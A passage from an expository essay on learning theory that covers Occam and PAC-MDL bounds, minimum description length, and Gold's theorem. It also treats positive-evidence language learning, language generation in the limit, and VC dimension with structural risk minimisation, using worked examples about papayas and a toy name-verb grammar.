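If a message produces no errors on the training examples and b errors on the test examples, the random split must have put all b errors into the test set. When the two sets are the same size, the chance of this is slightly less than 2^(−b). With confidence 1 − δ, an L-bit message that makes no training errors therefore makes at most about L + log2(1/δ) test errors. For the 16-bit rule, with 200 training strings, 200 test strings and 95% confidence, the exact limit is 19 test errors, or 9.5%. If there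 are also some training errors, the limit is calculated from the chance that a random split would put at least that many of the errors into the test set.

This version helps because the receiver already has the unlabelled examples. Suppose a rule calls a papaya tasty when its softness is above some cutoff. If the receiver has 400 papayas, the sender can state how many of them fall below the cutoff instead of the cutoff itself. There are 401 possible counts, so 9 bits are enough.

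Blum and Langford showed that several standard bounds, including those based on VC dimension, are related to the number of bits such a message needs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain that the PAC-MDL bound limits how far test error can exceed training error, so it too guards only against overfitting. The bound also applies to a particular finite test set and does not directly limit the true risk.

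### A bound that covers both errors

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, proved a guarantee that covers underfitting as well. Their hypotheses are probability distributions, and the examples need no labels. The guarantee uses the divergence D(p‖q), which is the average number of extra bits per observation when the data come from p but the sender uses the code that is best for q. If p is the true distribution and L(q) is the length of a hypothesis q, Barron and Cover's "index of resolvability", with the formula as their published correction gives it, is

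R(p) = the minimum over q of [L(q)/n + D(p‖q)].

We can calculate it for the child who hears n correct sentences.

- The name-verb rule matches the true distribution, so its divergence is zero and its total is 16/n.
- "Anything goes" has a divergence of 2, and its total stays at 2 however many sentences the child hears.
- A list with some correct sentences missing gives those sentences a probability of zero. Its code can't express them, so its divergence is infinite.
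- The complete list of 64 sentences has zero divergence, but its total is 512/n, which is 32 times as much as for the rule.

The index is therefore 2 bits up to the eighth sentence and 16/n after that, which is 0.8 bits after 20 sentences and 0.03 after 500. A hypothesis that is too broad or too narrow has a positive divergence that more data will not reduce, and an unnecessarily complicated one has a large L(q)/n. The index is small only if some hypothesis has both a small divergence and a small L(q)/n.

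Barron and Cover proved that the index limits how far the learner's choice is likely to be from the truth. Their proof requires the learner to give the hypothesis's length extra weight by minimising αL(q) + log2(1/q(data)), where the penalty factor α is greater than 1, rather than L(q) + log2(1/q(data)).

The proof is short for α = 2. Let A(q) be the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over all possible observations x. It equals 1 if q is the true distribution and is smaller otherwise.

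1. For n independent observations, the average of √(q(data)/p(data)) is A(q)^n. Dividing by A(q)^n gives a quantity whose average is 1.
2. Multiply this quantity by 2^(−L(q)) and add up the results for all hypotheses. By Kraft's inequality, the average of the sum is at most 1. The learner's choice, q*, contributes one term of the sum, so that term also has an average of at most 1, even though q* depends on the data.
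3. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The logarithm of the term for q* therefore has an average of at most zero. Rearranging, the average of 2 log2(1/A(q*)) is at most 1/n times the average of 2L(q*) + log2(p(data)/q*(data)).
4. The learner chose q* to make this last expression as small as possible. The limit is therefore no greater than the minimum over q of 2L(q)/n + D(p‖q).

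The quantity on the left, 2 log2(1/A(q*)), is a Rényi divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same. The limit on the right is the index with L(q) counted twice. In the example, a learner with α = 2 would choose "anything goes" until the sixteenth sentence instead of the eighth. After 500 sentences, its expected divergence from the truth would be at most 0.064 bits.

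*Risk Bounds on MDL Estimators for Linear Regression Models* (2024) states the theorem for any α above 1. As α approaches 1, the proof has to use weaker measures of the difference between distributions. In the limit, the measure is zero for any two distributions that cover the same outcomes, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof does not cover plain MDL, where α = 1, and plain MDL can fail. Zhang's *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (2006) improved on Barron and Cover's bounds, but its theorem for MDL also needs a factor above 1.

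*Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) states the theorem for any true distribution, but the index becomes small only if some hypothesis of reasonable length comes close to the truth. For a well-behaved model with k parameters, L is about (k/2) log2 n, so the index is roughly proportional to (log n)/n. Barron and Cover found that this kind of learner approaches the truth nearly as fast as one that already knows which class of distributions contains the truth. *Finite-sample risk bounds for maximum likelihood estimation with arbitrary penalties* (2017) derives risk bounds proportional to 1/n for such models, so the index overstates the risk by a factor that grows like log n.

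### Finding a short description

None of these guarantees provides a way to find a short hypothesis. The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer. No program can calculate it for every object. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the second program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

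A learner can compress a string and conclude that its complexity is at most a certain number of bits. In general, it can't confirm that no shorter program produces the string, because some shorter programs may still be running and no method can always tell whether they will stop.

A time limit removes this obstacle. The learner could run every program up to a given length for a fixed number of steps and see which ones produce the string. But with a length limit of 136 bits, it would have to try about 10^41 programs. Goldberg and colleagues discuss whether a much faster method could exist. A proposed program is easy to check by running it. But if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a string has a program within given limits on length and running time. One-way functions are easy to calculate and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on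 them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

The connection with cryptography comes from pseudorandom generators, which can be built from one-way functions. A generator expands a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. The generator and seed together give a short description of the long string, while nearly all truly random strings have no short description. A fast test for short descriptions would therefore distinguish the two.

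Finding the shortest hypothesis can be hard even in a simple class. Suppose a papaya has 1,000 yes-or-no features and is tasty exactly when three of them have particular values. Each condition names a feature and a value, which takes 11 bits, so the true rule takes 33 bits. To find the shortest rule that fits, the learner must find the smallest set of conditions that accepts every tasty papaya in the sample and rules out every bad one. This is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

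Kearns and Vazirani describe a greedy method that gets reasonably close. The learner keeps only the conditions that every tasty papaya in the sample meets. From these, it repeatedly picks the one that rules out the most remaining bad papayas. The three true conditions together rule out all the bad papayas, so at each step at least one of them rules out at least a third of those remaining. With m papayas in the sample, about 3 ln m steps are enough to rule out all the bad ones.

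For 1,000 papayas, this gives at most 21 conditions, or 231 bits. The Occam bound then limits the error to 16%, compared with 2.6% for the 33-bit rule. For 10,000 papayas, the greedy rule has at most 28 conditions and the limit is 2.2%. The learner needs more data because it did not find the shortest rule, but the guarantee still applies to the rule it found. Blumer and colleagues could therefore require only a nearly shortest hypothesis.

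In some classes, any hypothesis that fits the data is short enough to guarantee a low error on unseen cases, given enough examples. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of rules that add up weighted features and accept a case if the total passes a threshold. Linear programming finds weights that fit the examples in polynomial time whenever such weights exist. For n yes-or-no features there are at most 2^(n²) such rules, so each can be described in at most n² bits. With 20 features, that is 400 bits, and about 2,800 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a rule that fits them all has an error of at most 10%.

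Efficient learning algorithms can also be used to compress a sample's labels. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, discusses a 1990 result by Board and Pitt for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a hypothesis gives another hypothesis in the class. If a program can efficiently learn such a class to any required accuracy, it can learn a rule that fits most of the sample and then list the few examples the rule gets wrong. Together, the rule and its exceptions fit the whole sample, and when the sample is large enough they are much shorter than a list of all the labels.

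## Learning from positive examples alone

Many of the guarantees so far assumed that a teacher labels strings as correct or wrong. A rule that accepts too much will then eventually accept a string the teacher has labelled wrong. But children mostly hear positive examples, and no correct sentence can contradict a grammar that is too broad.

*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) gives an example from English. People often shorten "is", as in "He's taller than she is". A child could conclude that "is" can always be shortened, but English speakers don't say "He is taller than she's". Every shortened "is" that the child hears fits the overly broad rule. A puzzled look from an adult might help a child who said the wrong sentence, but children seem to get little such feedback and make little use of it. Some linguists concluded from this no-negative-evidence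 problem that children must be born knowing such restrictions.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold formalised the problem. The learner knows a collection of possible languages, each a set of sentences. A teacher picks one language and presents its sentences one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner names a language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

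Gold proved that no learner can do this for a collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Take the sentences "John is old", "John is very old", "John is very very old" and so on. The infinite language contains all of them, and each finite language contains a finite selection. The teacher can defeat any learner as follows:

1. Repeat "John is old" until the learner names the language that contains only this sentence.
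2. Add "John is very old", and repeat both sentences until the learner names the language that contains just these two.
3. Keep adding one sentence at a time in the same way.

If at some stage the learner never names the finite language being presented, it has failed to identify that language. Otherwise, the teacher eventually presents every sentence of the infinite language, while the learner keeps naming one finite language after another and never settles.

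Without the infinite language, the learner could guess that the language contains only the sentences heard so far, and it would be right once it had heard them all. But a learner that does this never identifies the infinite language, and one that always guesses the infinite language never identifies a finite one. Similar theorems hold for collections that contain only infinite languages.

Gold's teacher can choose each sentence to exploit the learner's guesses, which parents don't do. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, point out that this makes the problem unduly difficult. A child who has heard "went" many times and never "goed" has good reason to think that "goed" is wrong. A learner in Gold's setting can't safely conclude this, because the teacher may be withholding "goed" until after a billion examples of "went". Gold recognised that requiring success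 for every order of presentation might be too strict. Chater and Vitányi also object to requiring the learner to identify the language exactly, since any two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences.

### How absence becomes evidence

If the sentences are a fair sample of what people say, a missing sentence is informative. Suppose the language with eight names and eight verbs has an arbitrary gap, so that 63 of the 64 pairs are correct but nobody says "Anna yawns". The child hears n sentences, each picked at random from the 63.

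The rule "a name, then a verb" fits everything the child hears, and its total is still 16 + 6n bits. A sender can add the exception by using 6 more bits to identify one of the 64 pairs. Each sentence is then one of 63 and takes log2 63 bits, which saves log2(64/63), or about 0.0227 bits, per sentence. The savings make up for the extra 6 bits after 6/0.0227, or about 264 sentences.

| Sentences heard | Times "Anna yawns" should have come up if allowed | Bits saved on the sentences | Net saving after the 6 bits | Chance that an allowed pair is still missing |
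|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.3 | −3.7 | 1 in 5 |
| 264 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 0 | 1 in 64 |
| 500 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 16.7 | 1 in 7 million |

The number of bits saved equals log2(1/p), where p is the chance, given in the last column, that the pair is absent by accident. A 6-bit exception therefore saves as many bits as it adds when p has fallen to 2^(−6), or 1 in 64. Bayesian learners favour narrower hypotheses for the same reason, a preference known as the size principle.

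If none of the language's 64 pairs were missing, a child would on average still have one left to hear after 264 sentences, and would be about to forbid it by mistake. This happens because the calculation left out the bits needed to say that there is an exception. Those bits are unavoidable under Kraft's inequality, since 64 exceptions of 6 bits each would use up all the codewords and leave none for the rule without an exception. Each additional bit delays the switch by 44 sentences and halves the expected number of correct pairs that the child would forbid. With 4 additional bits, the switch comes after 440 sentences, and the expected number falls to 1/16. A child who does forbid a correct pair will eventually hear it and correct the mistake.

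In general, an exception that takes B bits to state saves that many bits once the forbidden form would have appeared about 0.69B times if it were allowed. If a restriction takes 100 bits to state and the form would have made up one sentence in 10,000, the child needs about 690,000 sentences. Hsu and colleagues describe a method that applies this reasoning to English. It compares two grammars that differ only in one restriction, measures how many bits the restriction saves on a large sample of text, and estimates how many years of listening a learner would need.

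### A learner that considers every computable process

So far the learner has chosen between two grammars. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that a similar method works for a learner that considers every process a computer could carry out.

Everything the child hears can be written as one long string of 0s and 1s, called x. We assume that a computer program produces this string, using coin flips wherever the speakers' choices are unpredictable. The probability that the program's output begins with x is μ(x). The learner doesn't know μ, and uses the "universal distribution" λ instead. λ(x) is the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, produces output beginning with x when it is fed coin flips. Each l-bit program has probability 2^(−l), so strings with short programs get most of the probability. The learner's probability that the next bit is 0 is λ(x0)/λ(x), where x0 is x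 followed by a 0.

The limit on the learner's errors depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that turns coin flips into strings with the probabilities μ. By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits. Let s_n be the expected squared difference between the probabilities that λ and μ give to the nth bit being 0. Solomonoff's prediction theorem is

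s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the expected error must shrink towards zero. The proof, which Chater and Vitányi give in full, follows the number of bits that the learner wastes:

1. The universal computer can produce x by first receiving the K(μ)-bit program for μ and then receiving coin flips that make this program output x. This happens with probability 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x), so λ(x) is at least that large.
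2. A code designed for λ is therefore at most K(μ) bits longer than the ideal code for μ, however long x becomes.
3. The expected waste on the whole string is the sum of the expected waste on each bit. If the learner's probability is off by d, it wastes at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average. The total waste is at most K(μ), so the squared errors add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

Chater and Vitányi used the same limit on waste to prove a theorem about each kind of grammatical error, counting in words instead of bits.

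For over-generalisation, let Δ_j be the probability that the learner is expected to give, when predicting the jth word, to words that the grammar does not allow there. Their theorem is

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + Δ_3 + … ≤ K(μ) / ln 2.

A learner that gives probability Δ to impossible words has only 1 − Δ left for the possible ones. It therefore wastes at least log2(1/(1 − Δ)) bits on average, which is at least Δ/ln 2. Since the total waste is at most K(μ), this argument gives a limit of K(μ) × ln 2, about half the published limit.

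For under-generalisation, the learner never rules out a possible sentence completely, because λ gives some probability to every string that μ can produce. But it could treat a common word as wildly improbable. Let Λ_j be the expected probability that the jth word turns out to be one whose probability the learner underestimated by a factor of f or more. For any f greater than e, which is about 2.718,

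Λ_1 + Λ_2 + Λ_3 + … ≤ K(μ) / log2(f/e).

Each word whose probability the learner underestimates by a factor of at least f takes at least log2 f bits more to encode than it should. The learner can save some bits on words whose probability it overestimates, but on average no more than log2 e bits per underestimated word, so the average net waste is at least log2(f/e) bits per underestimated word. The expected number of words that the learner underestimates at least tenfold is therefore at most 0.53 × K(μ), and the expected number it underestimates at least a thousandfold is at most 0.12 × K(μ).

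The same proof works for a learner that considers only two grammars. Suppose it gives "anything goes" a weight of 1 and the name-verb rule a weight of 2^(−16), and the language has no gap. With 16 bits in place of K(μ), the probability given to wrong strings, summed over all sentences, can't exceed 16 × ln 2, or about 11.1. The actual sum is about 6.4. The learner gives roughly three quarters of its probability to wrong strings for the first few sentences, and almost none after the twelfth.

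Unlike the guarantees for labelled strings, these theorems don't require independent examples. Each sentence can depend on everything before it, as sentences in a conversation do. The theorems do assume that everything the child hears is grammatical.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real learners. A computer can approximate λ but cannot calculate it exactly. Chater and Vitányi leave open whether a learner with limited computing power would do nearly as well or would learn almost nothing. *One Model for the Learning of Language*, which builds on their approach, notes that they assume sentences are sampled from a parent's own model of the language, while Gold considers the worst case. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that learning every computable language is still infeasible with this restriction on the data.

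Another problem is that K(μ) may be far larger than the length of a grammar, because the program for μ has to cover everything that influences what people say, including their knowledge of the world. Nobody knows how large it is. If it were 10 million bits, even the tighter limit would allow a learner to get all of the first 6.9 million words wrong, and Chater and Vitányi estimate that a child hears many millions of words a year. They present their theorems as an answer to the claim that no amount of positive examples could be enough. I think the theorems do answer it, but they provide little evidence that a child hears enough.

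### Producing sentences without identifying the language

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's hostile teacher but gave the learner an easier task. After each example, the learner must produce a sentence it has not heard. It succeeds if, from some point on, all the sentences it produces belong to the language. Every language in the collection must be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new sentences.

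They proved that a single method succeeds for every countable collection, meaning one that can be written as a list L1, L2, L3 and so on. All the infinite languages that grammars can define form such a collection, because each grammar is a finite text.

To see how this can be possible when identification is not, suppose the "sentences" are whole numbers. Each language is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers that goes up forever. Some languages have a lowest number, and others go down forever too. A learner who has seen 10 and 13 doesn't know whether the spacing is 3 or 1, or whether there is a lowest number. A teacher can use a version of Gold's trick to keep the learner from ever settling on an answer. But every language that contains 10 and 13 also contains 16, 19, 22 and so on, so the learner can safely produce those.

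In other collections, no new sentence is certain to be safe. If a language could also include any finite set of extra numbers, then everything the learner has seen so far might be extras. The learner can also fail if it tries the languages in order, moving on whenever an example contradicts the current one. If a language earlier in the list contains the whole of the true one, no positive example will ever contradict it, so without negative evidence the learner will stay there forever.

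Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by looking for "critical" languages. A language is critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies entirely inside every earlier language in the list that also fits them. After t examples, the learner finds the last critical language among the first t in the list and produces a new sentence from it.

Suppose the list begins with "anything goes", then English, and then the English sentences that start with "the". As long as every example starts with "the", all three languages are critical. The learner uses the narrowest of them, so its sentences are English. If an example starts with "a", the narrowest language no longer fits, and the learner goes back to English or moves on to a critical language further down the list.

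This works because only finitely many languages come before the true one. Any of them that doesn't contain the whole true language lacks at least one of its sentences, and is eliminated when the teacher eventually presents that sentence. Once all such languages are eliminated, every earlier language that still fits contains the true one, so the true language is critical and stays critical. Any critical language further down the list is a subset of it. The last critical language is therefore the true language or a part of it, so the learner can produce valid sentences without ever finding out which.

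If the set of candidate languages is finite, there is a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which the learner can always produce valid sentences. No such number exists for identifying the language. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next could have odd length, so the learner can't rule out the larger language. But it can produce valid sentences from the start by producing only even-length strings, which belong to both languages.

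### Validity and breadth

A learner can meet this standard while producing very little of the language. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that generates English by printing "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner has a similar weakness, because it can keep narrowing its output to smaller parts of the language. They compared its early invalid sentences to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of what it should. They left open whether a learner must give up breadth to guarantee validity.

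The answer depends on how one measures breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, build on lower density, a measure they proposed in 2025. The sentences of the language are listed in a fixed order, such as from most to least common, and the learner eventually produces some fraction of the first n. The lower density is the highest level that this fraction stays above, apart from shortfalls that shrink to zero as n grows.

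In 2025 they proved that, for every countable collection, a learner can guarantee a lower density of at least 1/8 while producing only finitely many invalid sentences, so by this measure it can be both valid and broad. They later raised the guarantee to 1/2. This is the best possible because the learner gets no credit for repeating the teacher's examples, and a teacher who presents one sentence for each of the learner's can present about half of the language's sentences first. If the learner produced C sentences per example, the limit would be C/(C + 1).

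However, a learner whose output has a lower density of 1/2 can still skip arbitrarily long stretches of the list. Kleinberg and Wei's 2026 theorems use a stricter measure, lower Banach density, which requires good coverage of every sufficiently long stretch. Under this measure, the best guarantee depends on the collection and the target language, and can be any number from 0 to 1/2. A single learner can achieve the best guarantee for every target in a collection.

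Language models often represent texts as points in a space with many dimensions, where a gap could be a neglected topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei proved that in two or more dimensions there may be no single best learner, because covering one possible target as well as possible can mean covering another less well. This holds even if one excludes regions that contain too few sentences for their size.

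Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, added deadlines. The ith sentence in the list counts only if the learner produces it by step D(i). They proved three theorems about the density of sentences produced on time:

- For some countable collections, a learner that makes only finitely many errors can't guarantee any density above zero, whatever the deadlines.
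- A learner that keeps making errors, but at a rate that falls to zero, can't guarantee any density above zero for some collections if the deadlines are proportional to i.
- If the deadlines grow faster than that, for example as i², a randomised learner with an error rate that falls to zero can achieve a density of 1/2 for every countable collection.

The first two results rely on a chain of nested languages whose union is one large language. Each language in the chain is a vanishing fraction of the large one. The teacher presents examples from one language for so long that a learner trying to avoid errors has to stay within it, and meanwhile the deadlines for most of the large language's sentences pass. The teacher then moves up to the next language and repeats this, much as Gold's teacher did. With deadlines of i², a learner gets a density of zero for some collections if its number of errors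 after t steps grows more slowly than √t. Any growth faster than √t is enough for the positive result.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, asked whether allowing infinitely many errors makes more collections learnable when there are no deadlines. Allowing them can help only with uncountable collections, which are too large to list, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner already handles every countable one with finitely many errors. For some uncountable collections, a learner has to make infinitely many errors, but the fraction of its output that is wrong can shrink towards zero. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which the lowest achievable long-run error rate is β. There is also a collection for which a teacher can prevent any given learner from producing any correct sentence.

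Panigrahi and colleagues combined this with breadth. For every such β and every density α from 0 to 1/2, some collection has a learner with error rate β and lower density α. No learner for that collection can have an error rate below β, and none can have a lower density above α, however many errors it makes. These limits don't apply to the languages that grammars can define, because those form a countable collection.

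Real examples also contain mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues let the teacher insert wrong sentences and leave out correct ones. Generation remains possible for every countable collection if and only if the fraction of contaminated examples falls to zero. Breadth is harder to preserve, because no learner can guarantee a positive density for every countable collection when there are infinitely many contaminated examples, however rare. The guarantee becomes possible again if the contaminated fraction falls to zero and the teacher can't depart too far from an order that puts simple examples before hard ones.

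Most of these theorems don't give the number of examples a learner needs. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) does, for a version of the problem in which the examples are random instead of chosen by a hostile teacher. Each language is a set of strings of a fixed length, and every string in it is equally likely to be an example. The learner has to produce strings with nearly the same probabilities, so it must be both approximately valid and approximately broad.

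With unlimited computing time, a learner can learn from positive examples alone by choosing the smallest hypothesis that accepts all the examples. This hypothesis gives the shortest description of the examples if all the hypotheses take the same number of bits to state. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, a measure of how many different labellings the class can fit.

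## Statistical learning theory: limiting what a class can fit

The Occam bound applies only if every hypothesis has a finite description. The papaya rules that set limits on colour and softness don't all have one, because the limits can be any real numbers. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis got around this by counting the different labellings a class can produce on a sample, since rules that give the sample the same labels have the same training error on it. The resulting guarantee depends on the class the learner chooses from, not on the length of the chosen hypothesis.

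### Shattering and VC dimension

A hypothesis class shatters a set of cases if, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

Take half-planes, the rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings. A line can leave all three points on the same side or cut off any one corner, and either side can be the positive one, which gives all eight. So half-planes shatter these three points. They can't shatter any four points, and there are two cases to check:

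- One point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. Label that point negative and the other three positive. Any half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, including the fourth point.
- The points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Label the ends of one diagonal positive and the ends of the other negative. A half-plane that contains both positive points also contains the crossing point. But the negative side is a half-plane too, so it would also have to contain the crossing point.

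The VC dimension of half-planes is therefore 3. They can't shatter three points on a line, but one shattered set of three is enough.

The papaya rules are rectangles on a chart of colour against softness, and their VC dimension is 4. They shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they can't shatter any set of five, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains the rest.

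The same definition applies to two-word strings. The rules that sort the 16 words into names and verbs, and accept only a name followed by a verb, form a class with VC dimension 15. The class shatters the 15 strings that start with "John" and end with one of the other words. If "John" is a name, a rule accepts one of these strings exactly when the second word is a verb, and those 15 words can be sorted in any way. The class cannot shatter 16 strings, because that would take 2^16 different labellings. There are 2^16 sortings, but "all names" and "all verbs" both reject every string, so they give the same labelling. By comparison, the class of all possible lists of strings shatters all 256 strings.

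### From capacity to a guarantee

For one hypothesis fixed in advance, the training error gets close to the true risk as the sample grows. A learner that picks its hypothesis after seeing the sample needs a stronger guarantee, one that covers every hypothesis in the class at once. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size that works for every source of examples. In a sample of at least that size, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class must have a training error within ε of its true risk. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what you see is what you get" guarantee, borrowing the phrase from Mikhail Belkin.

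With such a sample, the learner can choose the hypothesis with the lowest training error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The true risk of this hypothesis is at most ε above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class, and the best hypothesis's training error is at most ε above its own true risk. So the true risk of the learner's choice is at most 2ε above that of the best hypothesis.

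A finite VC dimension leads to uniform convergence because it limits the number of labellings a class can produce. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m cases in at most (m + 1)^d ways. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they can label 100 cases in at most about a million ways, out of roughly 10^30 possible labellings.

The next step is to imagine a second sample of the same size. If a hypothesis had a training error far below its true risk, it would probably make many more errors on the second sample than on the first. But for any one labelling of the combined cases, the chance that a random split into halves would divide the errors so unevenly is very small and shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of labellings grows only as a power of m, so the sum of these chances is still very small when m is large.

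If a class has infinite VC dimension, it shatters some set of 2m cases, however large m is. Suppose the source draws uniformly from those cases. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of those cases unseen, and the class contains a hypothesis that fits the sample perfectly and gets every unseen case wrong.

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory combines the two directions. A class has the uniform convergence property if and only if its VC dimension is finite. These are also exactly the classes that some method can learn in the "probably approximately correct" sense, and empirical risk minimisation learns all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and true risk is at most about

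c × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where c is a constant. This has the same form as the Occam bound for rules that fit imperfectly, with d in place of L ln 2.

Suppose one learner finds the name-verb rule by searching the 2^16 sortings, and another finds the same rule by searching all possible lists of strings. The rule is equally accurate in both cases, but the second learner had far more opportunities to find a rule that fitted by luck. At 95% confidence, the second learner's error term is therefore 3.8 times as large, and it would need 14 times as many examples to get the same guarantee.

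### One parameter, unlimited capacity

Capacity often increases with the number of parameters, as it does for polynomials of increasing degree, but not always. Vapnik's standard counterexample is the class of rules that accept a number x when sin(αx) is positive. This class has one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

To see why, suppose the points are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and α is π times a whole number that ends in 1. The tens digit of that number is 1 if the first point should be negative and 0 otherwise, the hundreds digit is set the same way for the second point, and so on. For example, to make only the second of three points negative, α is 101π. The values of αx are then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. Since the sine function repeats every 2π, sin(αx) is positive, negative and positive. The same method works for any number of points and any labels.

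The problem also shows up in the sine rule's description length. Each additional point adds a digit to α, so stating α takes at least as many bits as listing the labels, and the rule does not compress them. The approximation of ½ log2 n bits per parameter would underestimate this length, because it applies only to well-behaved models.

Some writers use the sine family to argue that capacity has little to do with simplicity, since a family with one parameter looks simple. Sterkenburg replies that a family able to fit any labelling is complex in a legitimate sense. Capacity also does not depend on the notation used for the hypotheses, whereas parameter counts and description lengths can. However, capacity measures the simplicity of a class, not of its individual members. As with the Occam bound, the rules in a small class can be arbitrarily complicated, a point Judea Pearl made in 1978.

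### Approximation error and estimation error

The true risk of the learner's choice is the sum of two errors. The approximation error is the lowest true risk of any hypothesis in the class. The estimation error is how far the true risk of the learner's choice exceeds that minimum. If the best rectangle misjudges 8% of papayas and the learner picks one that misjudges 11%, the approximation error is 8% and the estimation error is 3 percentage points.

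Tasting more papayas will reduce the 3 points of estimation error but not the 8 points of approximation error. A richer class of shapes might contain a rule with only 2% error, but its higher capacity would make the learner more likely to pick a rule much worse than the best one in the class. A learner overfits when its estimation error is too high and underfits when its approximation error is too high.

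The fundamental theorem limits only the estimation error. A class with a single hypothesis has no estimation error, even if that hypothesis is wrong on every example. The approximation error depends on how well the class matches the world, and the learner has to choose the class using prior knowledge of the problem.

With uniform convergence, if even the best rule in the class is bad, the training error will probably be high too, so the learner can notice the problem and look for a better class.

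### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a way to let the data help choose the class. Before seeing the sample, the learner lists a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. It gives the nth class a weight w(n), and the weights add up to at most 1. Each class then gets a share w(n) × δ of the acceptable failure probability, just as each hypothesis did in the Occam bound. The guarantees for all the classes therefore hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Structural risk minimisation selects the hypothesis with the lowest value of

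training error + c × √((d_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where d_n is the VC dimension of the nth class. A hypothesis that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their penalties.

In a second paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If c is 1, the confidence is 95% and there are 10,000 examples, the penalty is 5.7 percentage points for the 25th class and 10.4 for the 100th. The learner will therefore choose a hypothesis from the 100th class over one from the 25th only if its training error is at least 4.7 points lower. With a million examples, a difference of 0.47 points is enough. As the data accumulate, the learner can thus choose a more complex class for a smaller improvement in fit.

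The guarantee is weaker than the one for a single class. With high probability, the true risk of the chosen hypothesis is at most the lowest true risk in any of the classes plus twice the penalty for the class that contains the best hypothesis. Because that class is unknown, the number of examples needed can't be calculated in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this nonuniform learnability and show that it is possible exactly when the hypotheses can be divided into a sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension. The set of all polynomial rules meets this condition, although its VC dimension is infinite. The set of all possible rules on an infinite domain doesn't, which is one form of the no-free-lunch result.

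Universal consistency is an even weaker guarantee. It requires only that a learner's true risk eventually approaches the lowest possible risk, and the speed can depend on the unknown source. If the possible cases can be written as a list, a learner that memorises its examples and rejects everything else is universally consistent.

### Description length as a special case

Suppose every class in the sequence contains one hypothesis. A single hypothesis can't give two labels to the same case, so each class has a VC dimension of 0. If a hypothesis with an L-bit description gets a weight of 2^(−L), its penalty is c × √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m). With c = 1/√2, this gives exactly the earlier Occam bound for imperfect fits. Choosing a rule by training error and description length is therefore a special case of structural risk minimisation.

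Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this special case "minimum description length", but as Sterkenburg points out, it is only loosely related to the methods that usually go by that name. The two approaches can choose different rules. Suppose that, on 10,000 examples, a 100-bit rule gets 2% of the labels wrong and an 1,100-bit rule gets them all right. Identifying the short rule's errors takes about 1,414 bits, so its two-part code takes about 1,514 bits in total, compared with 1,100 for the long rule. A learner that minimises total description length therefore picks the long rule. Structural risk minimisation picks the short one, because its upper bound on the true risk, at 95% confidence, is 8.0% for the short rule and 19.6% for the long one. Part of the disagreement arises because the square-root penalty is loose for rules that fit perfectly. The sharper Occam bound for such rules puts the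 long rule's true risk at no more than 7.7%.

### Two arguments for preferring simplicity

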